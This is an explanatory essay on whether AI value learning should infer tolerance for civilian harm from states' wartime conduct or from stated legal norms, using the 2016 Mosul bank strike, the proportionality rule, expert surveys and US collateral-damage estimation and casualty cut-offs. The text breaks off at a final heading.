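# Inferring human values from tolerance of civilian harm in war and from stated norms

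## What does it mean to learn values from what states do or from what they say?

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system infers what people value from evidence, instead of being given a fixed goal by its designers. The evidence can be what people do or the principles they profess, and the system may learn different values depending on which it uses. War is a difficult case because states accept the proportionality rule, which bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, but also plan and carry out attacks in which they expect civilians to die. A state can do both without breaking the rule, which forbids only excessive harm. But the rule sets no numerical threshold for excessive harm, so a system that needed one would have to look for it in states' decisions about attacks.

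### A strike on a bank in Mosul

On 11 January 2016, US aircraft bombed a bank in central Mosul, an Iraqi city that Islamic State (ISIS) then held, to destroy the group's cash. According to a CNN report carried by WTKR (2016), aircraft and drones had watched the site for days to find when the fewest civilians would be near. Commanders chose dawn because civilians were around in daylight and ISIS staff worked there at night. Because the target was important, they had also been "willing to consider up to 50 civilian casualties".

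Anonymous officials supplied that figure, which is a ceiling and not a forecast, and "casualties" normally includes the injured. The actual toll was far lower, though counts differ. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm from air strikes, counts between two and seven civilians killed, including a husband and wife who lived next door. Three months later, US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters responsible for the region, officially found that the strike had killed one civilian and injured five. In its release *April 22* (2016), it expressed deep regret and said the strike had complied with the law of armed conflict.

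These facts count against two extreme conclusions a system might draw about how much the commanders valued the people near the bank. The commanders waited for days, which they would have had little reason to do if they gave those people no weight, unless they were worried only about publicity or legal trouble. But they then dropped two 2,000-pound bombs on a built-up neighbourhood, which they would not have done if they refused to trade any civilian life for a military gain. Any value between these extremes remains possible, and the system needs a method to narrow the range.

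### Inferring goals from choices

Daniel Dewey proposed value learning in a 2011 paper, "Learning What to Value". According to *Value Learning*, a reference page on the AI and reasoning forum LessWrong, Dewey's agent starts with a pool of possible utility functions (rankings of outcomes by how good they are) and gives each a probability. The agent updates the probabilities as evidence comes in, and chooses actions by their average utility across the functions, weighted by those probabilities. Dewey's proposal does not specify what the evidence should be.

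Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or its observed behaviour (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and the machine finds good behaviour by trial and error. This works for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1. It works badly where nobody can write the reward down, as in cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two well-known examples that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats.

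The system first records what someone chose and what else they could have chosen. It then assumes some link between choices and goals, typically that people pick better options more often than worse ones but make random mistakes. Finally, it searches for the goals that would make the recorded choices most likely. If drivers regularly take a longer road instead of a steep one, the system infers that they dislike hills and estimates how many extra minutes they will accept to avoid them. Google Maps has done this with 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust report that it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent, and they believe it is the largest published real-world use of the technique.

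In the Mosul case, the options included striking at dawn, striking at noon, using smaller bombs and leaving the bank alone. The assumed link between choices and goals matters much more here than it does for drivers. Commanders may have overestimated how much losing the cash would hurt ISIS, and they may have misjudged how many people slept nearby. A system that treats such errors as deliberate will infer the wrong goals. Observing more strikes does not by itself solve this problem, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves.

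Economists worked on the same inference long before AI researchers did. They call a preference inferred from someone's choices a revealed preference, an idea that goes back to a 1938 article by the American economist Paul Samuelson. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that person better off. If a shopper can afford either of two baskets of goods and buys the first, the economist can infer that the shopper prefers it without knowing anything about the shopper's feelings.

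Samuelson wanted to go further and define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not follow him, and he may later have changed his mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). The label "revealed preference" now covers several sharply different theories (Hands 2014, *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*). One difference that matters for strikes is whether a preference is anything more than a pattern of choices. If it is not, the ceiling of 50 was simply part of the American preference, and it makes no sense to ask whether it misrepresented that preference. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposite view, that preferences are real phenomena behind choices, much as electrons are real phenomena behind a physicist's readings. On their view, the ceiling is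 evidence of the preference and could mislead. A value learner that allows for mistakes assumes this second view, since a choice can only be a mistake relative to some goal behind it. It is harder to say what lies behind the choices of a state, which has no single mind.

### Predicting, describing and setting a standard

A system that studies the Mosul strike could be trying to predict what the United States will do next time, to describe what the United States values, or to find a standard for its own conduct, for instance when an officer asks it whether to recommend a strike. People call all three "learning values," but succeeding at one does not mean succeeding at the others.

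Prediction requires the fewest assumptions. Suppose surveillance finds another cash store, and planners expect a strike on it to cause 30 casualties. A system with enough past cases could forecast whether commanders would approve the strike by copying the pattern, much as a system trained on chess games can guess a player's next move. Researchers call this imitation learning, and it requires no assumption that the decisions were good or even that they served a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even an observer who predicts behaviour perfectly still cannot tell which goals produced it. In the Mosul case, commanders who cared little for Iraqi civilians could have approved the same strike as commanders who cared a great deal but believed that destroying the cash would save many other lives.

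For prediction alone, choices seem to be slightly better evidence than statements. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 further choices themselves. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74 per cent of these further choices when it had a person's earlier choices and 71 per cent when it had only the written instructions. Just two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. Much of the gap came from people's difficulty putting their preferences into words, since instructions written by an AI did about as well as the choices.

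The difference is small, and lotteries are very different from war. The scoring method would also matter more for states. Ellis and Huang scored both kinds of evidence by how well they matched later choices, which is the right test for an agent that is supposed to choose as its owner would. By that test, a person who writes down a principle and then fails to live up to it has given bad information. A treaty could also score badly and still accurately describe how a state believes it ought to fight.

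Describing what people value requires more than predicting what they will do, but it is also more useful. Rawat and Rust illustrate this with car taxes in Denmark, which have long been among the highest in the world and have hardly varied. Economists therefore had no past behaviour under other tax rates to copy. Instead, they inferred what Danish car owners wanted and used this to calculate how the owners would respond to rates the country had never tried. An accurate description of what commanders value could likewise help predict their decisions about a kind of target that no one has yet struck.

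However, describing someone's goals is different from sharing them. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, applies the technique to computer attackers.

Defenders try to learn an intruder's goals so that they can anticipate the next step, but nobody proposes that the defending software should adopt those goals. Similarly, a system with a perfect description of American values in January 2016 would know how much weight commanders gave to the people beside the bank, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give them itself.

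Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, trace the confusion to the word "values", which can mean either what people in fact find desirable or ethical principles. Observation can establish what people find desirable, but deriving ethical principles from observation alone means inferring an "ought" from an "is", as in the argument that few people are honest, therefore dishonesty is ethical. Adding the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences would fill the gap, but Kim and colleagues reject that premise because people cheat in small ways all the time and whole societies have condoned slavery. They also cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned conversation from Twitter users and soon repeated their racist remarks. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) distinguishes mimetic alignment,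 which imitates human behaviour, from anchored alignment, which ties the system to normative principles.

The same argument applies to what states say, so it does not settle the matter in favour of the treaty over the strike. It is also a fact about the world that governments have signed a rule or sincerely believe in it, and Kim and colleagues say explicitly that people's believing something to be ethical does not make it so. A designer who builds the proportionality rule into a system needs a reason other than the signatures to think that the rule is a good one or that states have the authority to set it. Such reasons may well exist.

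### Where conduct and statements overlap

A state's revealed tolerance is the level of expected civilian harm that its decisions show it will accept for a given military gain. A stated norm is a rule or principle that the state publicly accepts, such as a treaty provision or a rule in a military manual.

The word "expected" matters in the first definition. CENTCOM's release covered nine strikes that together killed 20 civilians, and it said that in five of them a vehicle or people moved unexpectedly after the weapons were in flight. If those accounts are right, we can infer little from the resulting casualties about what commanders had agreed to accept. Military gain matters just as much in the definition. Nine days after the bank strike, The Washington Times (2016) quoted David Deptula, a retired air force general, complaining that planners had left many important ISIS buildings standing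 because they insisted on zero civilian casualties. A system that studied only those buildings would infer a tolerance close to zero, which is very different from what it would infer from the bank strike alone, even though both cases come from the same air campaign in the same month.

A state's conduct can misrepresent its values, just as its statements can. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes stated preferences as tending to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers, and revealed preferences as what emerges when people face real constraints and trade-offs. But Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that people's circumstances, or a trade-off with another value, can lead them to act in ways that do not match what they value. For example, a commander with only large bombs available may accept more civilian harm than one with a choice of weapons, even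 if both care equally about civilians.

The two sources also overlap. Making a statement is itself an act, and it can have drawbacks for the state. When CENTCOM acknowledged the death in Mosul, it gave critics a confirmed case and put on record a legal position that others could hold it to. Conduct also follows rules. The days of surveillance, the choice of dawn and the ceiling itself all seem to follow written procedures, so a system that learned only from the strike would also learn something about the norms.

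Much of what outsiders know about military conduct also comes from statements. The figure of 50 is the most informative number in the Mosul case, and it is public only because officials talked to a reporter. The same month, Colonel Steven Warren, the American spokesman in Baghdad, said publicly that "we were prepared to accept civilian casualties", though VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that he was answering a question about a separate strike on ISIS cash. His remark is evidence about both what states do and what they say, and because he made it with an audience in mind, a system would have to judge how far to believe it.

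No known AI system learns its values mainly from records of strikes. Current language models learn mostly from text and from judgements of their answers, and the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning concerns road trips. The choice between conduct and stated norms therefore tests what value learning would commit a designer to if someone applied it to war. Designers have often left their choice implicit. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. It traces this habit to revealed preference theory. Treating preferences as values may do little harm when recommending driving routes. In the case of the Mosul bank, it would treat the limit on civilian harm that commanders set for one target as a measure of what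 the lives of people nearby were worth.

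## How many civilian deaths does the law of war allow?

The law of war sets no maximum number of civilian deaths for an attack. Whether a strike is lawful depends on what it would achieve and what else the commander could have done, so a strike that will probably kill one civilian can be illegal when another that will probably kill several is not. American commanders therefore used their own judgement in setting the limit of 50 casualties at the Mosul bank.

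The proportionality rule entered treaty law in 1977 through Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, finds it once in article 51(5)(b), which lists disproportionate attacks as a kind of indiscriminate attack, and twice in article 57, on precautions. All three passages use the same words for the harm that must not be excessive, which is "incidental loss of civilian life", injury to civilians, damage to civilian property, or a combination of these. A limit expressed only in deaths would therefore omit much of what a commander has to weigh. Injury includes disease, and Gillard sees no reason in principle to leave out mental harm, although it is hard to measure.

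### What the commander could expect

The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack is judged by what the commander could expect when deciding to launch it. In *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, Corn (2024) explains that a commander who launches an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm has committed a war crime even if the harm never happens. If a commander reasonably judges that the harm will not be clearly excessive, and it turns out to be, the attack is not a war crime.

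Lawyers call this the standard of the reasonable commander. Commanders must use the information reasonably available to them, and a mistake that results from unreasonable decision-making is a violation. For example, a commander who ignored surveillance showing that a building was crowded could not claim lack of knowledge as a defense.

Corn, a former US Army lawyer, gives two reasons for judging the decision and not the outcome. Nobody in combat has complete information, so a requirement to be right every time would be impossible to meet. And if casualties alone made an attack illegal, an enemy would gain by sheltering among civilians. Corn acknowledges a drawback, which is that the public's main information about an attack is nearly always its effects. Outsiders rarely see the estimate that the commander had beforehand.

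The treaty text also does not specify whether a commander facing uncertainty should weigh the average outcome, the worst case or the whole range. Suppose planners see a 90% chance that a building is empty and a 10% chance that a strike would kill 50 people asleep inside. The average is five deaths, although the actual toll would be either zero or 50.

### Incidental harm and deliberate attacks

The weighing applies only if the attacker is aiming at a lawful target, such as enemy fighters or a weapons store. Deliberately attacking civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting is illegal, no matter how few die or how much the attacker gains. A sniper who shoots one shopkeeper to frighten a town into surrender cannot defend the killing as proportionate because only one person died. The weighing covers only incidental harm, which Sari, in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality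 rule* (2025), defines as the "fortuitous and undesired consequence" of an attack on a military objective.

Courts often have to infer from an attacker's conduct whether harm was undesired. Sari discusses the International Criminal Court's 2014 judgment against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, over an attack on the village of Bogoro in 2003. The judges considered evidence such as the methods used and the number and status of the victims. They readily found that attackers who went after civilians with machetes had meant to kill them. But where the attackers had used violence against a group of fighters and civilians together, the judges could not tell whether the civilians were a target. A value learner faces much the same problem when it infers aims from conduct. Sari argues that taking all feasible precautions is strong evidence against an intent to kill civilians, since nobody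 can both avoid an outcome and pursue it. Failing to take precautions is not strong evidence of that intent, because a careless attacker may still have been aiming only at soldiers.

Luigi Daniele, a legal scholar whose 2024 article Sari disputes, comes close to setting a numerical limit by arguing that civilian harm is "incidental" only when it is the lesser effect of an attack. If an enemy unit were in the basement of a tower block full of civilians, a strike would mainly harm civilians, so Daniele would call it indiscriminate and therefore illegal, without weighing the civilian harm against the military advantage. According to Sari, this reasoning rules out any attack likely to affect about as many civilians and civilian objects as military targets, or more. A strike on one bank that might kill or injure 50 bystanders would be illegal without any weighing.

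Sari replies that the ban on indiscriminate attacks concerns how attackers direct their weapons, not how civilian harm compares with military gain, and that the only part of the ban that could cover the tower block depends on the proportionality rule. States and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) have also long held that commanders must weigh the deaths of civilians inside a military target. Sari's reading has more support in current law. Daniele's guiding idea, that protecting civilians should take priority over balancing their protection against military necessity, is partly a proposal for how lawyers should read the law.

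### The duty to take precautions

A strike can satisfy the proportionality rule and still be illegal, because Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to avoid civilian harm, or at least to minimise it. Suppose that bombing the Mosul bank at noon would have killed 20 people and bombing it at dawn would have killed three, with the same military gain. Even if 20 deaths were not excessive, a commander who could just as easily have waited for dawn would have broken the law by striking at noon. According to the report of an expert meeting that the ICRC held with Université Laval in 2016, incidental harm is lawful only if the attacker took feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive. Commanders must therefore take these precautions even when they expect fewer deaths than a ceiling of 50 allows.

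Attackers must also give a warning where circumstances permit, and cancel an attack if it becomes clear that it would break the rules. The ICRC notes that states disagree about which precautions are "feasible", partly because the answer can depend on how important and urgent the target is. A system that observed a commander attack without waiting would need information on whether waiting was feasible before it inferred anything about values.

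The precautions helped to get the proportionality rule into the treaty. Sari recounts that at the diplomatic conference in Geneva in the 1970s, Romania, Iraq, Poland and several other states opposed such a rule because it would in effect permit attacks that kill civilians. Some governments found the draft too uncertain and wanted it deleted or made more precise. Others answered that a total ban would be unrealistic where soldiers and civilians were close together. The negotiators agreed on the present wording after making it subject to the precautions in article 57.

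An ICRC representative told the conference that the ideal was to eliminate civilian losses, but that an impracticable rule would make the law less credible and less effective. The ICRC had therefore proposed a more modest rule that armies could follow. So a designer who infers values from the treaty instead of from the conduct of armies is still using a rule that negotiators had adjusted from the ideal to what they thought armies would obey.

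### Weighing harm against advantage

Commanders must weigh civilian harm against a "concrete and direct" military advantage. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the advantage must be substantial and relatively close, which excludes barely perceptible benefits and those that would appear only in the long term. A commander cannot justify deaths by a general hope of shortening the war. The Mosul bank is an awkward case because any gain from destroying banknotes comes later, when the group cannot pay its members or buy supplies.

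The rule permits more civilian deaths when lawyers define military advantage more broadly. Sari quotes a 2024 ICRC warning that some recent interpretations define military advantage "with increasing generosity" while excluding long-term effects on civilians from the harm. Both changes make an attack easier to justify without any change to the treaty's text.

This leaves the comparison itself. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a public policy scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes the difficulty as a missing coefficient in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. In symbols, let H be the expected civilian harm and A the anticipated military advantage. The rule then prohibits an attack when

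H > k × A

where k is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. The treaty provides no value for k and no unit for A. Destroying a headquarters and delaying an enemy column by six hours are both advantages, but armies have no agreed scale for comparing them, let alone for converting either into lives. Even the formula is a simplification, because H combines deaths, injuries and damaged buildings, which also lack a common unit.

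Gillard found that most military manuals repeat the treaty's language or give examples too extreme to show much about how armies interpret the rule. Armies often classify their more detailed doctrine and the cases they regard as lawful or unlawful. Their visible practice can also be a misleading guide to the law, because governments often impose stricter limits than the law does. In its 2011 air campaign in Libya, for example, NATO allowed no strikes that were expected to cause civilian casualties, but that policy doesn't show where its members thought the legal limit lay. Gillard nevertheless concludes that "excessive" is a "wide but not indeterminate standard".

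*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of military-law questions for language models, includes one about a strike that will probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without determining whether 15 casualties would be excessive.

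Public debate often replaces the legal rule with a ratio of civilians to fighters killed. In December 2023 the Israeli military spokesman Jonathan Conricus, asked about an assessment that the army had killed two Palestinian civilians for every Hamas fighter, called the ratio "tremendously positive". JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) treats the remark as confirmation that Israel considered two to one proportionate, but allows that Conricus may have meant proportionality in the law of self-defence, a separate test that compares a state's use of force with the armed attack it is answering. The rule in the Protocol applies to each attack, so an average across a campaign can hide individual attacks that were plainly excessive. Killing fighters is also only one form of military advantage. Destroying an ammunition depot may kill no fighters and still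 bring a large gain.

### The narrower war crime

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, criminalizes only some of the disproportionate attacks that the Protocol prohibits. The harm must be "clearly excessive" compared with the "overall" military advantage. Under a note to the court's definitions of crimes, this advantage need not be close to the target in time or place. Prosecutors must also prove that the attacker knew the attack would cause that much harm, as Corn explains, whereas a commander can breach the Protocol by unreasonably failing to foresee it.

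Some attacks therefore break the rule without being crimes under the Statute. Gillard warns against applying the Statute's limits to the Protocol, whose prohibition is broader. JUSTICE (2025), a lawyers' journal, quotes the legal scholar Michael Wells-Greco, who observes that even the Protocol uses "excessive" rather than "disproportionate", and so accepts that some losses are unavoidable. A system that learned the norm from criminal convictions would set the limit on civilian harm too high, because convictions cover only the clearest cases, and only those where prosecutors could prove what the commander knew.

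### States outside the Protocol

Russia, China, Britain and France are parties to Additional Protocol I, but the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are not. Some states outside the treaty still recognize the proportionality rule. The US Army's older field manual on land warfare had nearly the same test: incidental loss of life and property must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct advantage. The Pentagon's current Law of War Manual also includes the rule. Israel's High Court applied the principle in a 2006 case on targeted killings, describing it as the rule for when operations against fighters also harm civilians. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck list it as Rule 14 in the ICRC's study of customary law, which can bind states without a treaty.

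According to Gillard, some states outside the Protocol deny that a disproportionate attack counts as "indiscriminate" under customary law. Disproportionate attacks are banned either way. Most of the disagreement that affects how many civilian deaths the law allows is about the meaning of "excessive", a word that parties and non-parties to the Protocol both use.

### Testing whether experts agree

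If experts who knew the rule gave similar answers about the same attack, a system could learn the missing coefficient from them. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested this in an experiment with 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 US citizens. Participants read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

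The researchers judged reliability by whether experts gave similar answers, whether those answers responded to relevant facts, and how well the experts resisted biases. The academics and officers responded well to relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract, while ordinary citizens did less well. But neither group of experts reached a reasonable level of agreement among its members. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said they had hoped experts would help them arrive at the coefficient, "but they couldn't".

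Nationality also mattered. The Israel Democracy Institute, where two of the researchers presented the work, reports that Americans and non-Americans differed greatly in how far they agreed, among both academics and officers, and that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers. Daniel Statman, a philosopher who helped to draft the Israeli military's ethical code, described the Israelis as far less tolerant than their "international counterparts", but the study included officers from only two countries, so it supports only a comparison with Americans. The officers were also answering hypothetical questions, so their answers are evidence of what they think acceptable, or are willing to call acceptable, but do not establish what either army would do in a real strike.

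Ideology may be one source of disagreement. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), 331 lawyers and legal academics answered questions about targeted killings of suspected terrorists. Their judgements responded to relevant facts but were also related to ideology. The experiment concerned legal proportionality in general, not the Protocol's rule. If the same holds for the law of war, a system that averaged expert answers would learn partly from the politics of the experts sampled.

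### Should researchers survey proportionality at all?

Five years before *Unreliable Protection* appeared, the lawyers Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen criticised two similar surveys then circulating online, in *Surveying Proportionality* (Just Security, 2015). Each survey described a target and a number of civilian casualties and asked whether the attack was proportionate, yes or no. The lawyers wrote that most commanders would answer "I need more information". Commanders would want to know what other weapons were available, whether civilians moved around at different times of day, whether friendly troops were under fire and whether there would be another chance to strike.

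They also objected that the questionnaires invited people to judge attacks by their results, which is not the legal test. Above all, they objected to replacing the judgement of a reasonable commander with public opinion. If commanders believed critics would judge them only by casualties, they might stop taking the law seriously, and enemies would have more reason to surround themselves with civilians.

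Janina Dill, who had designed one of the surveys, replied in Just Security's *"Proportionate" Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think*. She had left out the context on purpose to isolate one decision. After a commander has considered the weapons, the timing and the wider battle, someone still has to decide how much loss of life the military gain is worth. If she had added tactical details, the answers would partly have reflected how people interpreted them. She agreed that her questions concerned results, and said she was not asking respondents to judge commanders. She also argued that weighing lives against military gain is a moral judgement, not a technical one. In some armed forces civilian leaders make it, and citizens of a democracy share responsibility for wars their governments fight in their name.

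Dill is persuasive on who may answer. Military training helps an officer estimate how many people a bomb will kill and how destroying a bridge will affect the enemy, but it does not obviously make the officer a better judge of how many lives the bridge is worth. The objection about context is harder to dismiss, because people who read a short scenario may fill the gaps differently. One officer may assume that the target will escape by morning, while another assumes that the army can try again next week. They could then name very different numbers even though they value civilian lives equally, so leaving out context may not fully isolate their moral judgement.

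*Unreliable Protection* partly addresses the complaint about expertise, since it included serving officers and they did not converge either. But its scenarios were also hypothetical, so some of the disagreement may reflect different assumptions about the battle rather than different values. To separate the two, researchers would need to ask participants what they had assumed, or give them enough detail to rule out the main alternative assumptions.

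### Disagreement over the number

A rule can have content even if experts disagree about how to apply it. People disagree about how much hair a man must lose to be bald, but everyone agrees that a man with no hair is bald. Suppose, with invented figures, that the most cautious experts would accept up to five civilian deaths to destroy a certain radar station and the most permissive would accept up to 50. They would disagree about a strike expected to kill 20 civilians, but all of them would allow one expected to kill two and forbid one expected to kill 500. The extreme examples in military manuals, which Gillard found unhelpful for locating the limit, are evidence that such clear cases exist.

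The rule also sets some constraints that don't depend on a number. If two attacks offer the same gain and one will kill more civilians, that one is harder to justify. The experts in the experiment largely reasoned this way, since their answers changed with the relevant facts. Sari also notes that the law does not let citizenship or allegiance affect the weighing, so a commander may not count enemy civilians for less than the attacker's own citizens. A system could learn these constraints from the stated norm with some confidence while remaining uncertain about k.

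A rule can have content and still protect people badly, which is closer to what De Wijze and colleagues concluded. If most real strikes fall in the disputed range, commanders who sincerely try to obey the rule will reach different decisions about similar targets, and civilians' safety will depend on who is in charge. Some of the clearest cases may also be illegal on other grounds, since a court can treat a very large number of victims as evidence that the attacker targeted civilians. The researchers' follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance, and proposes using virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, would emphasize the procedures an army follows before it decides to attack and when it investigates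 harm to civilians afterwards. Both proposals could improve decisions, but a planner who expects 20 deaths at the radar station would still have to decide whether 20 is too many.

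## What limits on expected civilian deaths have armed forces set?

The treaty sets no limit for a planner who expects 20 deaths at a radar station, but headquarters may set one. At various times since 2001, the United States has given its commanders a casualty cut-off, a number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs approval from someone more senior. Israel issued similar limits for Gaza in October 2023. A system estimating the missing coefficient k might well start with these numbers, because states choose them before the strikes. But each number applies to an estimate, so to interpret it the system would need to know how planners estimate casualties.

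### Estimating harm before a strike

The fullest public account of the American method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction dated one month before the strike on the Mosul bank. It reduces collateral damage estimation to five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, reduce the damage and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack cause? Is the harm excessive for the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

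Analysts begin by outlining the target and drawing a danger area around it. Its width depends on how far the weapon's effects reach and how far the weapon might miss. At the first of five levels, analysts use a single radius large enough for nearly any conventional weapon in the American inventory. If nothing civilian lies inside, the estimate is "low" and they can stop. Otherwise they move up a level and assume a more specific attack, such as a guided bomb, then a particular warhead, then a fuze that delays the explosion until the warhead is underground or inside the target. Each restriction shrinks the danger area but leaves the attackers fewer options, which can put the mission or their own forces at greater risk.

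People can be in danger even when the estimate is low. At the first three levels, the danger area ends where a person standing in the open has a less than 10% chance of a serious wound. Choosing 10% rather than 1% is a judgement about acceptable risk, made before anyone counts casualties.

If civilians remain inside the area after all this, analysts reach the fifth level and estimate casualties for each building:

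casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

Planners take the number of people from tables for different kinds of building by day and by night, unless they have better intelligence. For people indoors, the casualty factor is 1 if any part of the building is in the inner half of the danger radius, and 0.25 if the building is only in reach of the outer half.

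Suppose, with invented figures, that 6,000 square feet of an apartment block lie in the outer half, and that the block holds eight people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day. The estimates are 12 casualties for a night attack and three for a day attack. With a cut-off of 10, the analyst would mark the target "Day attack only", and the local commander could approve it. If the block stood slightly closer, so that a corner fell in the inner half, the factor would rise to 1 and the estimates to 48 and 12. Both exceed the cut-off, so the decision would go to the Secretary of Defense or the president, unless they had delegated it. A difference of a few metres in the block's position can quadruple the estimate and change who decides, while hardly changing the real danger to the residents.

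Several other armed forces work in a similar way. France published a doctrine, CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), which its national targeting centre wrote and defence ministry lawyers validated. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) lists schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands, and a NATO school, that teach from the same American course material. A system that found the same procedure in five countries should not treat it as five independent pieces of evidence about their values, since the countries may have adopted it because it was available and let them plan operations together.

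### What the estimate leaves out

The American method leaves out people whose presence planners cannot predict, such as pedestrians and passengers in passing cars. It also leaves out weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions, as when a bomb sets off stored ammunition. Planners don't have to make an estimate for tank guns or most aircraft cannon. The casualty figure omits damage to homes and other property, which also counts under the proportionality rule.

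The most serious omission from these estimates may be mistaken identity. According to a footnote in the Joint Chiefs' instruction, most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentifying the target. If analysts mistake a school for a barracks, they may carefully estimate the harm to the houses around it but count none of the civilians inside.

Two of these gaps occurred together in a March 2017 strike in the al-Jadidah neighbourhood of Mosul. According to Defense Daily, an American trade publication, a US bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives that ISIS had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there, and the investigating general concluded that the officer would have refused if he had known.

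Estimates can also be wrong because the data are poor. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later advised the Dutch organization PAX, told Defense Daily that his team had relied on old census figures. He also said that the Pentagon does not compare its predictions with actual deaths. The Pentagon replied that it routinely updates its methods, but that statistics on how well a particular estimation tool reduces casualties are generally not practical. Larry Lewis, who helped write a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed, saying that such statistics were practical and were necessary because predicted and actual harm differ.

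Revealed tolerance depends on the harm commanders expect, so an honest mistake in an estimate does not change it. But commanders who have reason to believe their estimates are too low, and do not check, are accepting more harm than the written figure indicates. The same figure could therefore reflect different attitudes in two armies if one had tried harder to check its estimates.

### American cut-offs from 2001 to 2018

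Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer who ran a drone operations cell in 2001, traces the American cut-offs for expected civilian deaths to the first day of the war in Afghanistan. He told Defense Daily that on 7 October 2001 an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar. A military lawyer in Florida objected that the four people around Omar might be civilians. Gersten's team was sure they were bodyguards but could not prove it, and Omar drove away.

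A few months later, CENTCOM held a conference to agree on limits in advance. According to Gersten, the main aim was to stop lawyers and others from second-guessing commanders. If the limit was six and four people stood near the target, the commander could go ahead. Gersten thinks the approach is mistaken because a number cannot replace a commander's judgement in fast-moving combat. He also described the limit as guidance from the president and senior commanders on "where we have a tolerance" for civilian casualties. This is the recollection of one participant who still regrets losing the target, but it is unusually direct evidence of what the limit was for.

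The limit was 30 expected civilian deaths during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Gersten said that the limit in Afghanistan varied with the target, from 30 for Osama bin Laden to typically zero for a low-level commander.

For much of Barack Obama's presidency, the limit on expected civilian deaths was zero for most targets. Defense Daily reports that it was relaxed at the end of 2016. *New War Rules Emphasize Need To Avoid Civilian Casualties*, by the local American television station WCCB Charlotte, covers the change in the campaign against ISIS. Senior defence officials said that military leaders could authorize strikes that might kill up to 10 civilians, if they considered this necessary to hit a critical target. Officials raised the limit from zero because they worried that the military was not being aggressive enough. One official said that commanders had used the wider authority only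 once in the previous year.

Even when the cut-off was zero, senior commanders could approve a strike expected to harm civilians. Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign, recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of CENTCOM, to ask for authority for 15 casualties. Austin said yes "100 times out of 100", in Gersten's words, and told him to use his own judgement. The ceiling of 50 for the Mosul bank also dates from this period, when zero was the rule for most targets. A system inferring how many expected civilian deaths the United States accepted would therefore arrive at zero or dozens, depending on whether it learned only from the standing cut-off or only from the bank.

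Observers still disagree about whether low cut-offs helped civilians. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, told Defense Daily there was strong evidence that they did, because a clear message from the top made commanders more careful. David Deptula, the retired general who had complained about spared ISIS buildings, replied in effect that a zero limit goes far beyond what the law requires and gives groups like ISIS more time to commit atrocities. If Deptula is right, a government could care deeply about civilians and still choose a high cut-off. A government could also choose a low one mainly to keep allies or avoid bad publicity, so its motives can't be inferred from the cut-off alone.

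### Removing the cut-off

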